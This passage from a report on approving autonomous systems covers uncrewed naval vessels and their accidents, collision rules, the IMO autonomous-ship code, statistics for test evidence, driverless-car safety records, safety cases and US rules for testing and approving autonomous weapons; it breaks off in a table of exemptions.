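Suppose faults serious enough to stop the ship happen at random, once every M hours on average. The chance of finishing a voyage of t hours without one is

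P = e^(−t/M)

If M is 1,000 hours, a 30-day voyage (720 hours) has about a 49 per cent chance of success. A ship would need an M of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year. Designers can duplicate important equipment, but a second engine doesn't help if both engines run on the same contaminated fuel.

People on shore can do little about a broken pump, and they may not see the ship's surroundings well. A satellite link adds delay, carries limited data and can weaken in bad weather. In a war, the enemy may also jam it. The ship therefore has to deal with ordinary traffic by itself.

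### Rules that rely on judgement

The collision regulations of 1972, known as COLREGs, apply to all vessels on the high seas, including warships. For vessels under power in clear weather, they distinguish three kinds of encounter:

- Overtaking. A vessel coming up from well behind another keeps clear of it.
- Head-on. Both vessels turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
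- Crossing. The vessel that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed.

A powered vessel normally also keeps clear of sailing boats, boats that are fishing and any vessel that can't manoeuvre. In fog, no vessel is entitled to hold its course and leave the other to give way.

The collision rules contain few numbers. Ships count as meeting head-on if their courses are opposite or "nearly" opposite, and they must act "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship. Even a vessel that should hold its course must act if the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. A programmer has to choose a threshold for that moment, which an officer learns to recognize from experience.

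### How the software handles another ship

A ship without a crew first has to detect the vessels around it. Radar measures their range and bearing. Many vessels also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but small boats often don't carry it and crews can switch it off. Cameras help with details radar can't show, such as whether a boat is fishing or which of its lights are visible. The software combines this information into one track for each vessel, but it may mistakenly merge two boats into a single track or discard a small boat as an echo from a wave.

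It then predicts how close each vessel will come. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

t = −(r · v) / |v|²  and  d = |r + vt|

If another ship is 3 nautical miles ahead and 0.3 miles to the right, on exactly the opposite course, and both ships are travelling at 20 knots, the formulas give a closest approach of 0.3 miles, or about 560 metres, in 270 seconds. An error of 5° in the other ship's estimated course would change that distance by about 240 metres.

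This encounter is hard to classify. Each ship is about 6° to the right of the other's bow. Software that classifies any ship within 10° of the bow as head-on will turn right, across the other ship's path. An officer on the other ship may decide that the two will pass safely starboard to starboard, and turn left to leave more room. The two ships would then be turning toward each other. The liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* collided in fog in 1956 after turning this way.

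Once it has classified the encounter, a typical planner predicts the results of many possible changes of course and speed, and rejects those that break a rule, come too close or lead into shallow water. It then picks whichever remaining option scores best. But a planner that selects the smallest safe detour and recalculates every second may produce a series of tiny turns, which COLREGs warn against because the other crew can't tell what the ship is doing. Designers therefore have to make the planner favor turns large enough for the other crew to notice.

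Run-time assurance, the backup used on the X-62A, is harder to arrange for crewless ships because there is no single recovery manoeuvre that is safe whatever the surrounding ships do.

### Two ships meeting at 20 knots

Suppose the ships are exactly head-on and detect each other at 3 nautical miles. They close at 40 knots, so they would meet in 3/40 of an hour, or 270 seconds. If a person on shore must decide how to respond, several delays reduce the time left to act. The values below are illustrative.

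| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and software establish the other ship's motion | 20 s | 60 s |
| The alert and images reach shore | 2 s | 10 s |
| The operator notices and turns to this ship | 10 s | 45 s |
| The operator works out what is happening | 20 s | 60 s |
| The operator decides and enters a command | 10 s | 20 s |
| The command reaches the ship | 1 s | 5 s |
| Time left | 207 s | 70 s |

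Performance standards allow a ship's radar up to a minute to show a new target's trend and up to three minutes to predict its motion, so the values in the slow column are not extreme.

The ship still has to turn. Assume it needs 30 seconds to settle on a course 45° to starboard and that the other ship does nothing. If D is the distance between them when the turn is complete, then for two ships of equal speed the closest approach is D × sin(45°/2), or about 0.38 D. In the quick case D is 1.97 miles and the ships pass 0.75 miles apart. In the slow case D is only 0.44 miles and they pass about 315 metres apart. If a heavier ship took 60 seconds to turn, the slow case would leave about 80 metres between the ships' centres, which for two large ships could mean a collision. (The sum ignores the sideways movement during the turn, so it is slightly pessimistic.)

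If software on board turned the ship as soon as it had the same slow radar track, the ship would pass 0.77 miles away. In this encounter, a remote operator is a poor backup for software that has failed to act.

Detecting the other ship earlier helps much more than having a faster operator. Large ships usually show up on radar well beyond 3 miles, and detection at 12 miles would give the same two ships 18 minutes of warning. Detection at only 3 miles is more likely with a small boat, heavy rain or a faulty sensor. The ship in the example would also gain 90 seconds by travelling at 10 knots instead of 20, so a grant of control should tie maximum speed to the range at which the ship can detect traffic.

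### From Sea Hunter to Defiant

The US Navy's larger uncrewed ships were first tested with people on board. DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 132-foot vessel meant to follow submarines, in 2016, and early trials carried a crew who could take over. In January 2019, its developer, Leidos, announced that Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew. People from an escort vessel had boarded briefly to check its electrical and propulsion systems, so the voyage was better evidence that the ship could navigate by itself than that its machinery could run unattended.

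The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme converted commercial supply vessels, which had room for a crew to stand by. According to the Pentagon, one of these vessels, Ranger, travelled about 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California in 2020, more than 97 per cent of it in autonomous mode. Another, Nomad, made a similar voyage of 4,421 miles in 2021, 98 per cent of it autonomously.

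The remaining 2 per cent of Nomad's voyage is about 88 miles. The Panama Canal, where ships take a pilot, probably accounts for 44 of them. The other 44 could be a few harbour entrances, or 66 times that someone took over for two minutes at 20 knots to avoid an accident. An approver would need to know how many times people took over and why, which a percentage of miles doesn't show.

Distance alone is even less informative. By the Navy's count, Sea Hunter, its sister Seahawk, Ranger, and Mariner (another Overlord vessel) sailed a combined total of more than 46,000 nautical miles in the Pacific in 2023 and early 2024. That is a good deal of experience operating such ships, but the total doesn't show how many of those miles were sailed without intervention.

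DARPA skipped the "optionally manned" stage with its next ship, Defiant, according to The Maritime Executive's *DARPA Christens U.S. Navy's First Fully-Unmanned Oceangoing Ship*. The 180-foot ship has no passageways for people, which makes it narrower and cheaper but removes the easiest way to supervise a trial, putting a crew on board. The agency first tested some of the equipment on other ships. DARPA's *Automated Fueling-At-Sea Test Completed for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Program* (2024) describes a test in which Mariner passed a refuelling probe to Ranger while the people on Ranger only watched.

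In September 2025, Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington state to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, an average of about 9 knots. It docked there several times using its own software and took on water in a refuelling rehearsal with nobody aboard. It then covered another 1,000 miles of open ocean by the end of the month. All these figures come from DARPA, which does not report how often people on shore intervened.

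Defiant's designers want it to operate for up to a year without human help, and its longest reported passage is about 1.4 per cent of that. Engineers then spent the winter improving its reliability. By late March 2026, the ship was in acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery software, so the 2,100 miles are partly evidence about software it no longer uses.

### The drone-boat accidents off California

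The Navy has also tested much smaller craft, and two of its tests went wrong in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when someone accidentally sent a command that started the vessel's engine. The vessel accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Others rescued the captain, who declined medical attention.

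The other accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. A boat made by Saronic stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), this was apparently the first prominent accidental collision between two drone vessels.

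*US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Neither accident involved a subtle question about COLREGs. The source was anonymous, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

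If that explanation is right, each part could have passed its own test and still failed when connected to the others. The danger is greater when a customer buys vehicles from one company and autonomy software from another, as the Air Force is doing with its uncrewed jets. An approver should ask for tests of the complete boat that include late, missing and contradictory commands. During a tow, a switch that physically disconnects the engine is better protection than a rule against starting it.

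The Navy appears not to have published what it changed. The clearest known consequence is that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not prove that this software caused either accident, and the company said it stood behind its product's safety.

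There seem to be no public reports of a later accident with these boats, but this is weak evidence that none happened, because the July collision became public only after Reuters obtained videos of it.

### Explosive boats and an order for 30 ships

In July 2026, US Central Command used three Saronic Corsairs carrying explosives to strike a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. This was the first American use of sea drones in combat, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The Navy did not control the boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). On 17 July, the Navy drove an explosive version of BlackSea's 16-foot GARC into a decommissioned warship off Hawaii, leaving a large hole at the waterline.

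The GARC test shows that the warhead worked, but not how much the software did. Military Times reports that operators either drive the GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar. Neither method would require the craft to work out a safe route through a busy shipping lane.

On 29 September, the Navy announced contracts with three companies for 30 medium uncrewed vessels at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). That is roughly $1.2 billion for a class of ship that the Navy has "persistently struggled" to field (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*). A month later, one drone vessel was on what *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) describes as a first deployment. Four others had crossed the Pacific in 2023, so "first" presumably means the first regular deployment rather than an experiment.

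### The IMO's code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. The code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July. It is voluntary, so governments can try it before any rules become binding.

The Code, which appears in full in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), requires the operator to describe where the ship may sail, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks belong to people and which to software. The government that registers the ship, or an organisation it recognises, issues a safety certificate, and each control centre on shore needs its own certificate for every ship it operates. Important software changes can require a new survey, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review. Under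 the Code, simulation should not replace full-scale testing.

If the ship leaves its permitted conditions, it should enter a "fallback state" chosen in advance. Stopping may not be safe, because the ship can drift onto rocks or get hit, as the Saronic boat was. Designers may therefore need several fallback states, such as anchoring near a coast and holding position in open water.

Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever the software is doing. The master may work on shore if nobody is on board, but otherwise must be on the ship. Software may draw up a voyage plan, but the master must approve it and any changes. A ship may have only one master at a time, and a replacement needs enough time to understand the situation before taking charge. The master must also be able to intervene through a control that is simple, works immediately and does not depend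 on the system it overrides.

These duties make clear who is responsible, but that person may not be able to prevent an accident. Under the Code, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time" to take control, but the slow operator in the 270-second example does not. A master on shore may also remain responsible for a ship that no longer receives commands.

The main part of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records related doubts from some governments. One argued that there was too little experience to treat a control centre on shore as part of a ship's bridge, but the final text lets governments do so. Another view was that the Code did not deal adequately with communications networks and that their capacity should be analysed. The objections seem well founded, since the Code calls for adequate connections but sets no maximum delay.

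IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee ran out of time to design the trial period meant to supply evidence for the binding rules, and postponed the work to its December 2026 session.

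### Where warships stand

The MASS Code excludes warships, naval support vessels and other government ships used only for non-commercial service. It therefore would not cover Defiant or the Navy's drone boats even if it were already binding.

The exclusion also avoids a legal dispute. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline, so lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel qualifies. The Code would not apply to an uncrewed Navy vessel on government service whether or not it counted as a warship.

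The Navy still has to follow COLREGs, but it decides what evidence is enough to show that its software complies. It could also adopt parts of the Code voluntarily. Under one provision, navigation software should coordinate with the ship's other systems so that they don't issue conflicting commands. Under another, there should be protection against starting machinery remotely while someone on board is working on it. Extending that protection to a vessel under tow would address the June 2025 accident.

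## How much test evidence is enough

The X-62A made 21 test flights in the campaign that led to its dogfights, and Defiant had sailed about 2,100 miles without a crew by the end of September 2025. Anyone asked to approve the next step for either machine would need to know how much they can conclude from a record of that length. This is easiest to calculate when nothing has gone wrong.

### What a faultless record shows

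Suppose each mission has the same chance p of failing, and the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance that n missions in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad system can still produce a clean record by luck, so the tester needs enough missions to make that luck unlikely. If C is the confidence the approver demands, such as 0.95, the requirement is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for the smallest n gives

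n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A tester needs 2,995 missions without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 fails (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, rounded up). For small failure rates, n missions without a failure show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing this record. People often misread it as the chance that this particular system is safe, which also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

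The same formula can give the highest failure rate that a faultless record doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence. For a hypothetical record of 21 faultless flights, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13 per cent. An aircraft that failed on one flight in eight would still complete 21 flights without a failure about 6 per cent of the time.

A good system can also fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 missions has half the failure rate the approver allows, but it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. Testers can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the number of missions required to about 4,740.

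Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what a failure does and how often the machines will operate. If each of the 500 combat-ready jets that the US Air Force wants flew 100 missions a year, that rate would produce 50 failures a year. That might be acceptable if a failure means returning early, but not if it means hitting a crewed aircraft, so each kind of failure needs its own limit.

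Before they see the results, testers have to define failure and decide where the record begins and ends. A system that fails once in 100 missions has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 missions chosen in advance without a failure. But it has about one chance in three of completing 300 in a row without a failure somewhere in its first 1,000. A supplier who advertises "300 missions since the last failure" may only be reporting the system's best stretch.

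### How the assumptions break

The formula assumes independent missions, but missions flown on the same day share weather, maintenance and crew. Suppose a record of 3,000 missions consists of 30 on each of 100 days, and results from the same day have a correlation ρ of 0.2. With m missions a day, the usual correction is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 3,000 / 6.8 ≈ 441

The 3,000 missions then support a limit of about 0.7 per cent instead of 0.1. (Machines that share software raise a related problem, since one fault can strike many of them together.)

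It also assumes that the software didn't change. If engineers retrained the policy after the sixteenth of the 21 flights, the new version has made only five flights, too few to rule out a failure rate of 45 per cent. Its failure rate is probably lower than that, and lower than the old version's, but retraining can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. For example, learning to play games lowered SIMA 2's scores in mathematics.

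A wider operating envelope breaks the assumption that conditions stay the same. Suppose a vehicle has completed 3,000 faultless missions, all by day, and its operator wants to run a fifth of future missions at night. The record puts no limit on the night failure rate, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is just over 20 per cent. After 100 faultless night missions, the night limit falls to about 3 per cent and the overall limit to roughly 0.7 per cent. Another 1,000 faultless day missions instead would have left the overall limit at just over 20 per cent.

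No programme can repeat its tests under every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces could combine in billions to trillions of ways.

### What can stand in for more missions

Engineers can search for failures in simulation and weight each one by how often its circumstances occur in reality. Suppose a person steps out from behind a parked lorry on one trip in 10,000. A tester makes this happen on 1,000 simulated trips, and the vehicle hits the person on 20 of them. The estimated accident rate is

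(1/10,000) × (20/1,000) = 2 per million trips

Ordinary simulated driving would produce one such accident per 500,000 trips on average. If testers vary many conditions at once, they weight each failed run by f(x)/q(x), where f(x) is the real probability of scenario x and q(x) is the probability of drawing it in the test. They then add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs.

This is legitimate if someone has measured how often these events really happen and checked that the simulator reproduces this kind of failure as it occurs on the real machine. The reality gap makes that match uncertain. If people step out ten times as often as assumed, the accident rate is ten times higher than estimated. The estimate also leaves out every type of accident that nobody thought to simulate.

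Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide information sooner. If past operation shows that one close pass in 200 ends in a collision, four close passes in 10,000 trips suggest about two collisions per million trips. The ratio of collisions to close passes has to come from the same system in similar conditions. The ratio for human drivers is a poor guide, because software may pass someone closely while in full control, or drive past a person it never detected and miss them by luck.

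Testers can also give earlier results partial credit. If a is the share of credit for each old mission, then

effective n = n_new + a × n_old

Suppose the old version completed 2,000 missions without a failure and the new one has completed 1,000. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent with no credit for the old missions, 0.2 per cent with a quarter credit and 0.1 per cent with full credit. The limit therefore depends on a, the fraction of credit given to the old missions, which somebody other than the supplier should set before the new results arrive. A corrected spelling mistake on the operator's screen might justify nearly full credit. A retrained policy might get no credit for its choices, even if the vehicle's engines and radio keep theirs. An order to reuse earlier approvals doesn't change how the limit is calculated.

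One way to defend a value of *a* is to run both versions of the system through the same scenarios and compare their actions. If the actions differ in 30 per cent of the scenarios, a high value of *a* is hard to justify. But agreement on old scenarios doesn't show that the versions would agree on new ones.

For simple software, engineers can sometimes prove that a rule holds for every permitted input, which no number of tests could show. The switch that takes control from an agent is a good candidate. Engineers might prove that it always disconnects the agent below a calculated height. This would replace many tests of the switching logic, but it would not protect a jet whose computer held the wrong weight, so testers still have to measure the sensors, the data and the machine. Engineers cannot yet prove that a large learned policy chooses well, partly because nobody can write down exactly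 what that means.

### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars have the longest civil record. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, to show a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The zero-failure formula gives the same result. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

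In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock said that even 10 million would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016). She and Kalra concluded that test-driving alone could not establish whether the cars were safe before they went on sale.

Regulators therefore had to let the cars onto roads without that proof. California does this in stages, and its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Each stage produces evidence for the next while limiting how many people are exposed to a mistake.

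The department can also withdraw a permit. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Pulling over is normally cautious, but it caused harm in this crash, so testers need to look for situations in which a fallback is dangerous.

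By the end of March 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven about 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to the distance RAND asked for. Waymo reports 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or 47 fewer crashes, and 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

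Those figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance is a very poor explanation for a gap that large, even though 3 is a small number. Allowing for random variation in that count, the reduction is probably between 82 and 99 per cent, if the benchmark is right.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the human rate in RAND's calculation, a fleet would have about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, and about a 9 per cent chance of having none by luck. The fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week by June, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so it has probably passed 275 million since. But a fleet that drives for years gets new software along the way, so the total covers more than one version.

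CleanTechnica also quotes Waymo's claim that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. This is weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, because drivers with exactly the human crash rate would have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

A comparison of crash rates depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built a human benchmark from state records and used it to compare eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Serious injuries are more likely to be reported, so that comparison is more trustworthy. Waymo's current benchmarks cover surface streets, so they are a poor guide to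 its safety on motorways.

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Their criticism deserves attention because Waymo chooses how to present the data and employs the people who publish the comparisons, although the safety benefit looks too large to be explained by a modest error in the benchmark. Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Such incidents would not appear in the injury figures unless a car hit a child.

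### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety and show that their virtual test tools are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. After sale, manufacturers must keep monitoring its performance and reporting the results, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

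This is a sensible response to RAND's problem. A manufacturer can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before its first sale, so regulators ask for several kinds of evidence beforehand and keep collecting more afterwards. This approach leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement, since "competent" and "unreasonable" have no obvious numerical values.

The forum adopted two texts, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. The first covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but early 2027 seems more likely for the first text because governments normally get six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation of that kind. The FIA, the international motoring federation,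 welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### How a safety case works, and what defeats it

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this truck will not hit people on this road". The people writing it break that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or an inspection. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. People often leave out this argument, and a folder of test reports is hard to judge without it.

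Safety engineers call a doubt that could invalidate a safety case a defeater. Suppose the case claims that a truck will not hit pedestrians. A video of the truck hitting a dummy contradicts that claim directly. If the tests used a different scanner from the one on the truck, their results don't support the claim. Even sound tests don't support it for children, or for someone kneeling to tie a shoe, if they used only upright adult dummies.

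The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so somebody else should list the doubts. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with a long record was safe.

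Suppose an army wants to move an uncrewed supply truck from a fenced range to a road on a base, where soldiers walk and drive. The main claim is that the truck will hit a person on fewer than 1 trip in 10,000, in daylight and dry weather and at no more than 18 kilometres per hour. The figures in this example are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
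| People rarely step in front of the truck | Crewed trucks met this on 1 trip in 50 during a month of counting | People may behave differently around an empty cab | Count again with the uncrewed truck and a safety operator on board |
| The policy brakes for them | 300 staged crossings without a miss | The developers may have trained on the same dummies | New dummies and crossing points that the developers have not seen |
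| A separate scanner stops the truck if the policy doesn't | 600 trials without a miss | Dust may blind both the cameras and the scanner | Tests of both together with dirty sensors |
| The truck runs the version that passed | A locked software version, checked at each start | A supplier may update the scanner separately | Ending the permission when any listed part changes |

By the 3/n rule, the policy misses fewer than 1 per cent of crossings and the scanner fewer than 0.5 per cent. If their failures are independent, the chance of hitting someone is below about

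(1/50) × 0.01 × 0.005 = 1 in a million trips

If the scanner fails on exactly the occasions when the policy does, the calculation has to drop one of the two factors. Using the scanner's limit alone gives (1/50) × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000 trips, which just meets the target. Over a 600-trip trial, the chance of hitting someone would be up to 6 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent if the failures were independent.

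The test with dirty sensors therefore matters more than another 300 crossings in clean air. Until someone runs that test, the approver could allow the truck onto the road only with a safety operator on board and for a fixed number of trips. The operator would also record every hard stop and close pass, which would help to check the first row.

These calculations can make a safety case look more exact than it is. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends safety cases, which it calls assurance cases, but says it is hard to work out how much confidence to place in a whole case when parts of it rest on judgement.

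### What the Pentagon asks testers to do

The American armed forces separate developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary troops can use a weapon in realistic conditions. The autonomy guidebook, which covers developmental testing, recommends combining simulation, proof, live tests and other methods because no single one gives enough evidence. It also recommends certifying a system task by task, much as people earn qualifications during training. This approach suits decisions about granting control, since a truck could be approved for one road before anyone considers the next.

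The guidebook suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough. An approver should be cautious with these curves, because most of the models behind them do not account for a change of environment. A failure rate that has been falling on a test range may jump when the machine is used elsewhere.

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), asks testers to examine emergent behaviour and check whether users trust a system to the right degree. In March 2025, the Washington research institute CNAS (2025) called for a common technical framework across the armed forces.

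The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets stricter rules for operational testing. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Their plans must specify when and how often engineers train the models, including during test events, and what retesting follows. Programmes also need a plan for spotting changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests, so the rules cover wider operating envelopes as well as retraining.

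But the manual's December 2024 text excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. Officials intended to add them once test procedures had matured. The manual therefore gives the most guidance for image classifiers and the least for agents that learn by trial and error, which are harder to test.

### The cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon office that wrote the manual, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, also checks the armed services' testing. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight notes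 in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons into service faster but might remove an independent check. A year later, Congress's audit agency, GAO, had evidence on both points. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The air warfare group fell from 14 posts to 4, then rose to 6, and the naval group fell from 15 to 6, then rose to 8.

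The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Still, there were about 3.8 programmes per authorised civilian post in January, up from about 3.0 before the cuts.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. Their office had lost most of its posts, which may colour their views, but the staffing figures support their account of the workload. The office was still analysing its staffing needs in June 2026. In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) sent a letter about the review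 that cited a USNI News report of an 80 per cent cut to the test office's budget.

With fewer specialists checking each programme, a test report that lists no shortfalls is weaker evidence that the weapon has none. An approver can partly make up for this by asking who outside the programme examined the raw data and whether that person had tested a similar system.

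## Approving an AI system to use weapons

US forces need more than test results before they can use a new weapon, because a weapon may pass all its tests and still be illegal. Lawyers review the weapon, testers check it, and for some autonomous weapons three senior defence officials must also agree, once before development and again before fielding. These steps overlap because the lawyers and the officials both need the testers' results.

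### The legal review

When US military lawyers review a weapon, they mainly check whether a treaty bans it, whether its design would cause needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a particular military target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. If the weapon needs senior approval, a preliminary review comes before development and a full one before fielding.

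When learned software chooses the targets, whether a weapon is indiscriminate can depend on where troops use it. Suppose the software recognises 98 per cent of enemy troop carriers and mistakes 1 bus in 100 for a carrier. On a desert road with 50 carriers and 2 buses, it would target about 49 carriers and almost certainly no buses. On a road into a city with 5 carriers and 1,000 buses, it would target about 5 carriers and 10 buses, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilian. A lawyer needs to know this weapon's operating envelope before approving it, and the approval should cover only that envelope.

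The review doesn't approve individual attacks, so a commander still has to decide at the time of each one whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain.

### What the directive asks of testers

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, whichever purchasing route a programme uses. The services therefore can't use a faster route to avoid testing autonomous weapons, as the operational test office's staff feared they might. But the directive makes the service that owns the weapon responsible for testing it, and the test office may never review test results from programmes it doesn't oversee.

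After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and look for new operating states, such as "searching" or "cleared to fire". If the change alters the order in which states can follow one another, the whole weapon may need new operational tests. For example, an update might let a drone go from "searching" to "attacking" without passing through "waiting for approval". The drone could then attack without approval, which would make it a different kind of weapon even if each state worked exactly as before.

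The directive calls for unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", with the qualification that this doesn't mean never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive doesn't specify an acceptable rate, and someone has to choose one before testers can calculate how many trials they need.

Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Quick corrections are useful in a war, but each one produces a version that the lawyers and senior officials never saw, so someone has to judge whether their approval still covers it.

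### Who signs

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each stage, unless the directive exempts it. Any one of them can stop it by refusing.

| Official | Signs before formal development | Signs before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Yes | No |
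| Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | No | Yes |

Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets, and that testing plans are proportionate to the harm a mistake could cause. Before fielding, they require demonstrations that operators understand the weapon's limits and can switch its functions off. The service must also have a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use.

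The directive's definitions leave much activity outside these two decisions. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so a company can build and train an early version before the first approval. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A service could therefore fly an armed autonomous aircraft in repeated exercises without the second approval, but would need it to send even a prototype on a real operation.

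### Which weapons are exempt

The directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons and some autonomous weapons used for defence or for non-lethal attacks on equipment. The cases below apply its text to hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
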